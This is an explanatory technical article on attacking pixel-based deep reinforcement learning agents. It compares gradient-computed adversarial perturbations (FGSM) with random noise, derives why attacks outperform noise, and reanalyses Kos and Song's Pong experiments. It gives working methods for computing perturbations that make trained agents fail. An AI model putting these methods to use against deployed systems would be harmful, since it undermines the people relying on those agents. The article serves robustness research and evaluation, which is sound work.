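# Adversarial perturbations and random noise as attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents that see pixels

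## Pixel-based agents, adversarial perturbations and random noise

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control an agent in an environment, often a video game, by adjusting the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward. The network's input can be the raw pixels on a screen. Work on image classifiers in the early 2010s showed that a tiny change to a picture, computed from the classifier's weights, can make the classifier confidently give a wrong answer, even though a person doesn't notice the change. In 2017 two groups independently showed that the same kind of change makes game-playing agents fail. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, computed to make the agent choose a worse action. Random noise also changes the input, but it is drawn from a fixed distribution without using any knowledge of the agent.

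### How an agent learns to play from pixels

Many of the experiments use games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the pattern that later work mostly follows. The console puts out 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels in a palette of 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels around the playing area. One frame cannot show which way a ball is moving, so the network received the last four frames stacked together, a total of 28,224 numbers. It had one output for each possible action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. The agent chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between (every third frame in Space Invaders, because the blinking lasers were invisible with a step of four). Details vary between studies;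 for example, Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, used frames of 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 numbers each.

The reward is the change in the game score. The agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes into an action, or into probabilities over actions, and here it is a neural network. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in one episode. In Pong the return runs from −21 to +21. In the 2013 experiments, a player pressing buttons at random averaged −20.4, an expert human −3 and the trained network 20. An attack's damage is the fall in return, so an attack on a good Pong agent can do at most about 40 points of damage.

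During training, most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. An agent's value function is its estimate of the discounted reward still to come from its current state. Mnih and colleagues plotted this estimate over 30 frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. It jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. A Q-value is the same kind of estimate for one particular action in the current state.

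Four training algorithms recur in the attack experiments.

DQN (deep Q-network), a method from 2013, uses a network to estimate a Q-value for every action, and the agent plays the action with the highest Q-value. Training samples moments at random from a memory of past play and moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted highest Q-value of the next state.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). A single network outputs action probabilities and a value estimate, and training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the value estimate predicted. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and update the shared weights without waiting for one another, whereas in A2C they update synchronously.

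*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) also adjusts action probabilities directly. It puts a hard limit on how far one update may move the policy, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a simpler relative of TRPO. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) dropped TRPO's hard limit on policy changes and instead removed the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20 per cent in one update.

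DQN gives the agent a deterministic policy, while the other three produce probabilities, a difference that matters when computing an attack. The 2013 network beat earlier methods on six of the seven games tested, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success on 57 games to 2020.

### What the attacker may change

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts of such a system that an attacker could target: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. The comparison between noise and adversarial perturbations concerns only the observations. Training is over and the network's weights are fixed. The attacker alters frames before they reach the network, while the game continues from its true state.

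Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formally defined this setting in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The attacker replaces the true state s with ν(s), which must lie in a set B(s) of permitted neighbours of s. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the game continues from s. In their example, a car plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The error changes only what the car observes. An attacker who changed the car's mass or put a hostile driver on the road would change the true state, which is a different problem with its own literature.

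Under this threat model, an altered frame does no harm unless it changes the agent's action. If it does, the harm can continue after that frame, because the game proceeds from the state the wrong action led to. For example, a Pong agent that moves its paddle the wrong way may be unable to reach the ball even if the following frames are unaltered. By contrast, when an image classifier mislabels one picture, the error doesn't affect how it classifies the next.

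Zhang and colleagues proved that the worst permitted attacker can reduce a policy's value by at most a constant α times the largest shift it can cause in the action probabilities, measured from 0 (no shift) to 1 (no overlap between the old probabilities and the new). The constant is α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest single reward. For γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no value can exceed 100 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the attacker can hardly move the probabilities. It is more useful as a guide to training, where it suggests keeping the probabilities steady under small changes to the input, than as a forecast of damage. The same paper describes a toy game with three states in which the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing under attack. A policy that acts at random loses nothing in this game, because its actions don't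 depend on what it sees.

### The fast gradient sign method

The standard way to compute a perturbation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers. It is easiest to see for a linear function. Let the output be w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w a list of weights, and let the attacker add a change η in which no entry exceeds ε in size. This ε is the perturbation bound, the most by which any one pixel may change, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The output then moves by

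w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

Each term is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best choice is therefore η = ε·sign(w), which raises the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn if the average absolute weight is m. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the rise is about 28 times the average absolute weight. For a fixed ε, the effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas the effect of a random change typically grows only with the square root of that number.

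A neural network is not linear, but close to a given input its loss J, the quantity that training drives down, is roughly so:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇ₓJ,

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient, the list of rates at which J changes with each pixel. The same argument now gives

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ).

One backward pass through the network supplies the gradient. The attacker needs the weights for that, which makes this a white-box attack.

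Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave so linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that classifiers are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the linearity assumption behind FGSM. The method can still work when the assumption doesn't hold exactly, because it only needs the gradient's signs to give a harmful direction, and in practice they usually do.

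For a classifier, J measures how far the output is from the correct label. A policy has no correct label: nobody has marked the right move on each frame of Pong. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used the agent's own preferred action instead. Write a* for the action to which the policy gives the highest probability on the unaltered frame. The loss is then

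J = −log π(a* | x),

and raising it lowers the probability of a*. This presumes that the agent plays well. If a* was a blunder to begin with, pushing the agent off it may improve its play.

DQN needs one more step. Its agent simply takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a very small change to a pixel almost never alters which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives the attacker no direction. Huang and colleagues got round this by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax,

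p(a) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b),

and computing the loss from those. The gradient becomes Σ_b p(b)∇ₓQ(x, b) − ∇ₓQ(x, a*). In words, FGSM moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the Q-value of the preferred action relative to a weighted average of all of them. The softmax exists only in the attacker's calculation; the agent goes on playing the action with the highest Q-value.

FGSM pushes the agent away from its preferred action but does not target a particular alternative. Kos and Song checked each of the six actions available in Pong and found only three distinct effects, so some of the switches an attacker causes do the agent no harm. Stronger attacks take several gradient steps or search for the action with the worst consequences. The loss measured under FGSM is therefore best read as a minimum for the damage a white-box attacker with the same ε could do.

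### Measuring the size of a change

Limiting each pixel separately is one way to define "small", and its name is the ℓ∞ bound. The ℓ2 bound limits the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 bound limits the sum of the absolute changes. Huang and colleagues set the three limits so that a change of exactly ε on every pixel just fits inside each of them. With g for the gradient and d for the number of inputs:

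| Bound | Limit on η | Best change under the linear approximation | Rise in the loss | Limit for ε = 0.001, d = 28,224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | no entry above ε | ε·sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | 0.001 on each pixel |
| ℓ2 | length at most ε√d | ε√d·g/‖g‖₂ | ε√d‖g‖₂ | length 0.168 |
| ℓ1 | sum at most εd | push the pixels with the largest gradients to black or white until the budget runs out | at most εd‖g‖∞ | sum 28.2 |

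‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, ‖g‖₂ is its length and ‖g‖∞ is its largest absolute entry. Any change within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ2 limit, and any change within the ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit. The same ε therefore allows an ℓ1 attacker a wider range of changes than an ℓ∞ attacker.

An ℓ∞ perturbation appears as a faint speckle over the whole picture. An ℓ1 budget of 28.2, by contrast, is enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white without changing the other 28,196. In one Pong example from Huang and colleagues, the attack used this budget to draw a false ball below the real one.

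Different kinds of random noise can differ in size under the same nominal bound. Uniform noise adds an independent value to each pixel, drawn with equal probability from anywhere between −ε and ε. Its typical size per pixel (the root mean square) is ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. *Defensive Quantization* (2019), a study of image classifiers, includes uniform noise among its attacks and ranks it the weakest because it uses no knowledge of the data or the network. Random-sign noise adds either +ε or −ε to each pixel with equal probability. It has exactly the same ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 size as an FGSM perturbation whose entries are all ±ε, so it is the closest control, differing only in the pattern of signs. Gaussian noise is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It has no maximum value, so an experimenter must either cut off its tails or match it to an attack by ℓ2 length.

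Kos and Song drew their noise from a uniform distribution between 0 and β, the noise bound. This noise can only brighten pixels, so it raises the brightness of the whole image by β/2 on average, in addition to adding speckle. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with a mean of zero has an expected effect of zero on any linear function, but Kos and Song's noise lacks this property because its mean is above zero.

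### One grey level

A digital image usually stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. When pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one step is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Rounding a perturbed pixel back to the nearest step erases any change smaller than half a step, about 0.002. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.001 changes each pixel by a quarter of a step, so rounding removes it. At ε = 0.005 the change is 1.3 steps, which rounds to one. Rounding helps the attacker when a change is just over half a step, since a change of 0.0021 becomes 0.0039.

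Rounding affects uniform noise differently because the noise values spread over the whole range. At ε = 0.005, it removes the change on about 39 per cent of the pixels and shifts the rest by one level.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) treats this gap between the real-valued image an attacker computes and the whole-number image a system accepts as a problem in its own right. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), rounding rarely affects the success of FGSM on classifiers at ε = 0.1, but it can't be ignored for much smaller changes. Many attacks on game-playing agents use changes in this smaller range. Huang and colleagues show a Pong frame in which a perturbation that would vanish in 8-bit encoding makes the agent miss the ball. An attacker needs write access to the floating-point numbers that enter the network to make a change that small,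 and altering the picture on the screen or the image file is not enough.

Values of ε from different papers can also be compared only on the same pixel scale, and not every paper scales pixels from 0 to 1. An ε of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, for example, is 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues give 0.007 as the size of one grey level for a network whose inputs are not scaled from 0 to 1.

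### Two fair ways to compare noise with an attack

Suppose that an agent's return in Pong drops from 20 to −20 under FGSM. The agent may be fragile in general, because it was trained only on clean frames and any speckle throws it off. Or it may have a targeted weakness, tolerating almost every change of that size but failing on the particular pattern that the attacker computed. A noise baseline distinguishes these explanations by repeating the run with random noise of the same size in place of the adversarial perturbation. If the return falls to −20 again, using the gradient made no measurable difference. If it stays at 20, the direction of the change caused the drop. The distinction matters in practice because a dirty lens or a compressed video feed will break a generally fragile agent, whereas someone has to look for a targeted weakness to exploit it.

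An experimenter can fix ε, apply FGSM and noise with that same bound in separate runs, and compare the damage. This isolates the effect of the perturbation's direction, most cleanly with random-sign noise. But returns have a minimum and a maximum, so a single value of ε can hide a real difference. Both runs may end near −21 at a large ε or stay near 20 at a tiny one. Testing a range of values is much safer.

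Another method is to raise the noise until it does as much damage as the attack, then compare their sizes. The resulting ratio, such as "the noise must be ten times larger", is easy to understand, and choosing a level of damage between the extremes avoids comparing agents that have already reached the lowest possible score. But the ratio can change with the level of damage and with the measure of size. For example, uniform noise with the same ℓ∞ bound as an FGSM perturbation has only 58 per cent of its ℓ2 length. Very strong noise may also hide the ball from a human player, in which case the agent's failure is no longer evidence of a flaw in the network.

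In both comparisons, the two conditions must have the same number of injections, where an injection is a perturbation added to one frame. If noise were added to every frame but an attack only to every tenth, a difference in results could come from either the kind of perturbation or its frequency. Both comparisons also need repeated episodes because returns vary from game to game even without interference. Huang and colleagues averaged each of their results over ten episodes for this reason. A noise baseline adds further variation because the noise itself is random.

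## Why a random change of the same size does less

Suppose that a policy chooses between two actions, and that its score for the preferred action exceeds its score for the other by w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values. The agent switches when this lead drops below zero. FGSM cuts the lead by ε‖w‖₁, that is, by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Random-sign noise of the same size changes it by

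ε(s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_d w_d),

where d is the number of inputs and each sᵢ is a random sign, +1 or −1. Most of this sum cancels. Its average is zero, and because the signs are independent its variance is ε²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²). The typical change, measured by the standard deviation, is therefore ε‖w‖₂, and half the time it widens the lead.

### The ratio for a linear score

FGSM moves the lead ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as far as random signs typically do. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most √d, where d is the number of pixel values in the input, with equality only when all the weights have the same absolute size. This upper limit is 42 for one frame of 42 by 42 pixels (d = 1,764) and 168 for four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels (d = 28,224).

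The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is lower when the weights differ in absolute size. If the d weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. Then ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ and ‖w‖₂ is about σ√d, so the ratio is about 0.8√d, which gives 34 for the single frame and 134 for the stack. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that when the change to each pixel is limited separately, this ratio also determines, up to constants, how many times larger random noise must be than an adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's decision.

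The ratio also depends on how many of the pixels affect the score, and how evenly. A score that depended equally on the 16 pixels around a ball, and on nothing else, would have a ratio of 4 at any screen size. For a robot policy that reads 16 joint angles and speeds, the ratio can't exceed 4, so noise should come closer to matching the effect of an attack there. Experiments on simulated robots can test this.

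The kind of noise also matters. Uniform noise, whose typical size is 0.58ε per pixel, raises the ratios for Gaussian weights to 58 and 232. Kos and Song's noise also brightens the image on average, which shifts the lead by a further (β/2)(w₁ + … + w_d). This shift is small if the positive and negative weights balance, but they may not. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a toy task in which each image contains a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can sort them perfectly by adding up the pixels, ignoring the line's direction. All its weights are equal, so noise between 0 and β moves its score on average half as far as FGSM with ε = β, whatever the number of pixels. Against an agent that relied on brightness in this way, Kos and Song's noise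 would be nearly as effective as an adversarial attack.

### Distance to the decision boundary

The same square root can be derived from geometry. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two options have equal scores, is flat when the scores are linear, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, so a random change must be much larger to cross it.

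If the boundary is flat and the noise is k times as long, in Euclidean length, as the shortest change that reaches it, one random draw crosses the boundary with probability close to Φ(−√d/k). Here d is the number of input dimensions and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Length of the noise (k) | Chance of crossing, 1,764 inputs | Chance of crossing, 28,224 inputs |
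|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 75,000 | about 10⁻⁶³ |
| 20 | 1.8% | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 42 | 16% | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 84 | 31% | 2.3% |
| 168 | 40% | 16% |

Even in this simplest case, how much larger the noise must be depends on how often it has to change the agent's decision. On the larger input, noise 84 times as long as the attack changes one decision in 44, while noise 42 times as long changes almost none.

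Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this picture into theorems that also cover an attacker with partial freedom. In what they call semi-random noise, chance picks m directions and the attacker looks for the shortest harmful change that combines them. With m = 1 the attacker can only scale one random pattern up or down, and with m = d the attack is unrestricted. Let r be the length of the shortest change that reaches the boundary and r_S the length of the shortest one within the random m-dimensional subspace S. For a linear classifier with L classes,

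√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · r ≤ r_S ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r

holds with probability above 1 − 2(L+1)δ. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the chosen δ, but not on d. At δ = 0.05 both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250, so the theorem pins r_S down closely.

It is much looser for a single random direction. Putting m = 1 and δ = 0.05 into the formulas places r_S anywhere between 0.31√d and 33√d times r, and for two classes the guarantee holds only with probability above 70 per cent. The order of magnitude is what the theorem establishes here. (For a flat boundary between two classes, direct calculation gives a median of about 1.5√d.)

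With m = 0.01d, the factor √(d/m) is 10. The stack of four frames has 28,224 dimensions, so an attacker limited to combinations of 282 random patterns needs a change only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

### What curvature does

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and the theorem survives only if the curvature is small. Fawzi and colleagues measure it with balls: at each point of the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits entirely on one side, choosing whichever side allows less room. The curvature κ is one divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on that boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0. For nonlinear classifiers with smooth boundaries, they require

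κ · r_k ≤ 0.2m/(ζ₂d)

for every class k whose boundary lies near the input, where r_k is the shortest distance to that boundary. The same inequality as before then holds, with the left side multiplied by 0.875 and the right side by 1.45, with probability above 1 − 4(L+2)δ.

A rough calculation shows where d/m comes from. A change in a random subspace travels about √(d/m)·r, mostly sideways, before it reaches the boundary. Over a sideways distance t, a surface with radius of curvature R bends away from its tangent plane by about t²/(2R), which here is dr²/(2mR). This bend must be small compared with r, so R must be large compared with dr/(2m). Noise reaches the boundary sooner than the theorem predicts if the boundary bends towards the input, and may never reach it if the boundary bends away.

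This condition is hard to meet for pure noise. With 28,224 inputs and m = 1, the radius would have to exceed 140,000 times the shortest distance, even if ζ₂ were as small as 1. With m = 282, it would have to exceed about 500 times that distance.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image classifiers. Two were small networks called LeNets, one trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The other two, VGG-F and VGG-19, were larger and trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each classifier, they took 1,000 images, drew a random subspace for each image, and divided the measured ratio r_S/r by √(d/m), so perfect agreement would give 1. The averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 for m between d/100 and d/4. At m = d/100, they were 1.05 and 1.10 for the two LeNets and 1.04 for both VGG networks, though individual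 images varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on the digits.

They plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries instead of measuring the curvature κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly straight except where the boundaries of different classes met. The evidence for low curvature is therefore the slices and the accuracy of the predictions, both of which come from classifiers. A DQN agent that plays the highest-scoring action has the same kind of boundaries, but maps of the actions a Pong agent chooses for inputs close to a given frame show fragmented regions, which make the low-curvature assumption less plausible.

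Results for pure noise also fit a nearly flat decision boundary. Franceschi and colleagues tuned one constant on a linear digit classifier and used it unchanged to predict how much noise VGG-19 could take before 1.5 per cent of the noise samples changed its label. The prediction was accurate on 200 ImageNet images for every type of noise they tried. For uniform noise with a limit on each pixel, their formula gives a limit of about 0.41√d times the smallest adversarial bound, where d is the number of input values. That is roughly 160 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found networks less linear along FGSM directions than along random ones, but this doesn't contradict these results, because a function made of many linear pieces can still have a nearly flat boundary.

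The factor of 10 applies to Euclidean length. Experiments on agents usually limit the change to each pixel instead, and a restricted attacker then fares worse. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) showed that success under this limit depends on ε·m/d. An attacker who may change only 1 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random, can use only 1 per cent of the terms in ‖w‖₁ and so needs an ε 100 times as large. This is consistent with the factor of 10, because a change 100 times as large on a hundredth of the pixels has only ten times the Euclidean length. On digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the curves of attack success against ε nearly coincided after this rescaling, and success dropped significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 per cent of the inputs.

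### Failures under noise as a sign of nearby failures

An agent that rarely fails under noise may still fail on images close to the original, but failures under noise are stronger evidence that such images exist. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates the distance to the nearest error for a linear model. If the model misclassifies a fraction μ of the copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, that distance is exactly −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For an error rate of 1 per cent, it is 2.33σ, while a typical noisy copy of an image with d values is about σ√d away. In the paper's example, with σ = 0.1 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away and the nearest error 0.23. With four stacked Atari frames, the distances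 would be 168σ and 2.33σ, a factor of 72.

Ford and colleagues tested whether networks behave this way. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps within a fixed bound. For most images, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, the distance to the nearest error was close to the linear prediction. The network trained on adversarial examples departed from the prediction the most, with errors further away than predicted.

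Ford and colleagues also compared the networks with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't assume linearity. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves an image into some set with probability μ below one half, the median distance from the *noisy* images to that set is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For an agent, the set could be all the frames on which it would choose a different action. So if noise switches the agent's action on 1 per cent of noisy versions of a frame, at least half of all noisy versions lie within 2.33σ of a switch. This holds for every policy that maps each frame to one action, but it doesn't guarantee a switch equally close to the clean frame. Ford and colleagues found such an exception in a digit classifier, where training on adversarial examples improved resistance to small perturbations but not to noise.

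The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a related bound for data spread over a high-dimensional sphere, but states that the bound proves nothing about real images, which are not spread that way. Game frames, with a fixed background and a few moving objects, are even less uniformly spread.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how easily noise misses a weakness that an attack finds. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes and ran a gradient attack on every image. Around each image that the attack could fool, they drew 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the attack, and counted the image if even one draw fooled the network. These are their median results on test images:

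| Images | Fooled by the attack | Of those, fooled by noise up to 2× | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |

The attack fooled ResNet50, a full ImageNet classifier, on 94.2 per cent of images. Random noise up to ten times as large fooled it on 2.5 per cent of those images.

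Noise does badly here, but much better than it would against a flat boundary. With 3,072 inputs and k = 10, the chance that any of 2,000 draws crosses a flat boundary is about 3 in 100,000, compared with the observed 40 per cent. Sutton and colleagues' attack may have made larger changes than necessary. If they were typically 1.6 times as long as the shortest ones that work, the prediction for a flat boundary would be close to 40 per cent. Boundaries that bend towards the image would also make noise more likely to succeed. Either way, √d is more reliable as a guide to the order of magnitude than as a forecast for a particular network.

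Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the difference between adversarial perturbations and random noise disappears. If typical inputs lie closer to the decision boundary as the dimension grows, noise keeps a fixed chance of crossing it. They treat this as a defect that no useful classifier would have. It is less odd in an agent, because two actions are almost equally good on many frames.

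If errors under noise and adversarial errors are so closely tied, training on noisy images should help against attacks, but the evidence is mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM fooled digit classifiers on 89.4 per cent of images when they were trained without noise, 86.2 per cent after training with random-sign noise, 90.4 per cent after training with uniform noise, and 17.9 per cent after training on FGSM examples. Ford and colleagues report a moderate gain in robustness from Gaussian noise, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant gain on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) report that training on noise reduced adversarial errors by around 90 per cent, but on a controlled visual task in which they approximated training on unlimited data.

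### From one decision to a whole episode

None of these results concerns return. The step from a changed action to lost reward has one part that can be proved. Let V(s) be the expected return still to come from the true state s if the agent plays on undisturbed, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity if it first takes action a. These are true expectations without discounting, not the network's estimates. Suppose a perturbation makes the agent take action aₜ in state sₜ. Since Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected reward for that step plus the expected V of the next state, the V terms cancel when the steps of an episode are added up, leaving

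expected damage = expected sum over t of [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the sum runs over the states that the disturbed agent reaches. This is a standard identity, the performance difference lemma, and it holds for noise and attacks alike. For an agent that always plays its highest-scoring action, only the changed actions count, and each adds its own price. The price is zero if the two actions do the same thing, as several do in Pong, and negative if the agent was about to blunder.

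The rest is argument, and it depends on the game and the training algorithm.

For a DQN agent, the preferred action's lead over another is the difference between their Q-values, which estimates how much reward the agent would lose by switching. Noise rarely overturns a lead above two or three times ε‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the lead, whereas FGSM can overturn leads up to ε‖g‖₁. If the Q-values are accurate, noise therefore mostly causes mistakes that lose little reward. Assuming Gaussian weights and the four-frame input, FGSM with the same ε can also change decisions with more than fifty times as much reward at stake. The argument is weaker for A3C, TRPO and PPO because their networks output probabilities, and training can give an action a high probability even when little reward depends on it.

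An attacker can also make the agent's mistakes consecutive, while random noise scatters them. If fresh noise switches 1 per cent of decisions independently, the agent makes about ten wrong moves in 1,000 decisions, and the chance that any particular run of five is all wrong is one in ten billion. In practice the mistakes cluster a little more than this, because a close decision tends to stay close for several frames. After a single wrong move, a Pong agent sees its paddle out of place on the next frame and can steer back. An attacker who can switch every decision can make all five wrong. Even if the agent never steered back, 100 one-step pushes in random directions would typically move the paddle about 10 steps, while 100 in the same direction would move it 100. FGSM does not push the agent towards a fixed target, but it makes the agent's preferred action less likely, and that action may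 well be the one that would correct the last mistake.

This explanation only partly fits Kos and Song's noise. The speckle changes from frame to frame, but the average brightening stays at β/2, so any effect of brightness on the agent can be in the same direction across frames.

The argument about timing would fail in a game where every wrong move ended the episode. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate would survive 1,000 decisions about four times in 100,000, so noise would be practically as destructive as an attack. The only general guarantee is that the most damaging attacker with bound ε does at least as much harm as noise within the same bound, which is true almost by definition because that attacker could choose the same changes. FGSM is not the most damaging attacker, and no theorem guarantees that it lowers an agent's return more than noise does.

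## Pong: random noise against FGSM

Kos and Song trained an agent to play Pong, then added either random noise or an FGSM perturbation to every frame it saw. The FGSM perturbations ruined the agent's play at a much smaller size than noise did, though the exact factor is less certain than Kos and Song imply.

### The agent and the four runs

Kos and Song trained their agent with A3C. They cropped each frame, shrank it to 42 by 42 pixels and converted it to greyscale. They trained the agent on unperturbed frames until it had reached the best possible return for a number of episodes before attacking it. Their FGSM attack used the same kind of loss as Huang and colleagues', and they drew their random noise from the uniform distribution Unif(0, β). They altered every frame in both conditions, so the number of injections was the same.

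Kos and Song don't name their code or give the scale of their pixel values. Their description matches OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016), a public A3C program for Pong that also produces frames of 42 by 42 pixels and divides pixel values by 255 to give a range of 0 to 1. The results also suggest this range. If pixels ran from 0 to 255, noise with β = 0.05 would change a pixel by at most a twentieth of one grey level, which seems too little to hurt the agent. In any case, the ratio between two perturbation sizes is the same on either scale.

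OpenAI's program feeds the network one frame at a time and uses a recurrent layer to carry information from earlier frames forward. If Kos and Song's network also had a recurrent layer, perturbing one frame could affect later decisions too.

They plotted two noise levels and two FGSM levels. The sizes below follow from the definitions, with the Euclidean length taken over all 1,764 pixels:

| Added to every frame | Largest pixel change | Root-mean-square change | Euclidean length | Effect on play |
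|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.042 | attack succeeded |
| FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.21 | attack succeeded |
| Noise, β = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0115 | 0.48 | little |
| Noise, β = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0289 | 1.21 | severe |

The last column is in words because Kos and Song plot the returns as curves and don't report averages or the number of evaluation episodes. The horizontal axes extend to 10 and 12 million steps in the noise plots and to 8 and 6 million in the FGSM plots, so the four runs may not have used the same trained network.

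This agent had both a targeted weakness and a general fragility, the two problems that a noise baseline is meant to tell apart. It tolerated noise with β = 0.02 but failed under a much smaller computed change. Noise with β = 0.05 also harmed its play, though it adds at most 13 grey levels out of 255 to a pixel, and about 6 on average, which should leave the ball and paddles easy for a person to see.

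### One order of magnitude or several

Kos and Song write in their introduction that adversarial examples are "an order of magnitude more effective" than random noise, but in their results section this becomes "orders of magnitude". They don't define "effective", but the natural reading is that noise must be that much larger than an FGSM perturbation to do the same damage.

Four runs can't measure that ratio, but they can bound it. The noise level at which play collapses lies somewhere between β = 0.02 and β = 0.05. The corresponding level for FGSM is 0.001 or lower, because the smallest perturbation they plotted already worked. The ratio of the largest pixel changes is therefore

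noise threshold / FGSM threshold > 0.02 / 0.001 = 20.

Kos and Song's published runs give no upper bound on the ratio, because FGSM never failed in them. The true ratio would be between 20 and 50 if FGSM stopped working just below 0.001, but at least 200 if it still worked at 0.0001. FGSM must stop working at some size, because *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares attacks in Pong and another Atari game, notes that it loses strength as its perturbation shrinks.

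The bound depends entirely on the run at ε = 0.001. With only the run at 0.005, it would be 0.02/0.005 = 4.

It also depends on the measure of size. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε, while most of the noise values are well below β. The mean square of a value drawn from Unif(0, β) is

(1/β) ∫₀^β x² dx = β²/3,

so the root-mean-square change is β/√3. For β = 0.02 this is 0.0115, and the ratio to FGSM at 0.001 is above about 11.5.

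"An order of magnitude" is therefore a fair description by either measure. "Orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100. Measured by the largest pixel change, FGSM would have to work at 0.0005 or below to reach that factor, even if noise were harmless almost up to β = 0.05. FGSM may well work at that size, but none of the plotted runs tested it.

### Noise that brightens the picture

Because Kos and Song's noise is never negative, it consists of a constant brightening of β/2 plus uniform speckle between −β/2 and β/2. The mean squares of the two parts add up to the total:

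β²/4 + β²/12 = β²/3.

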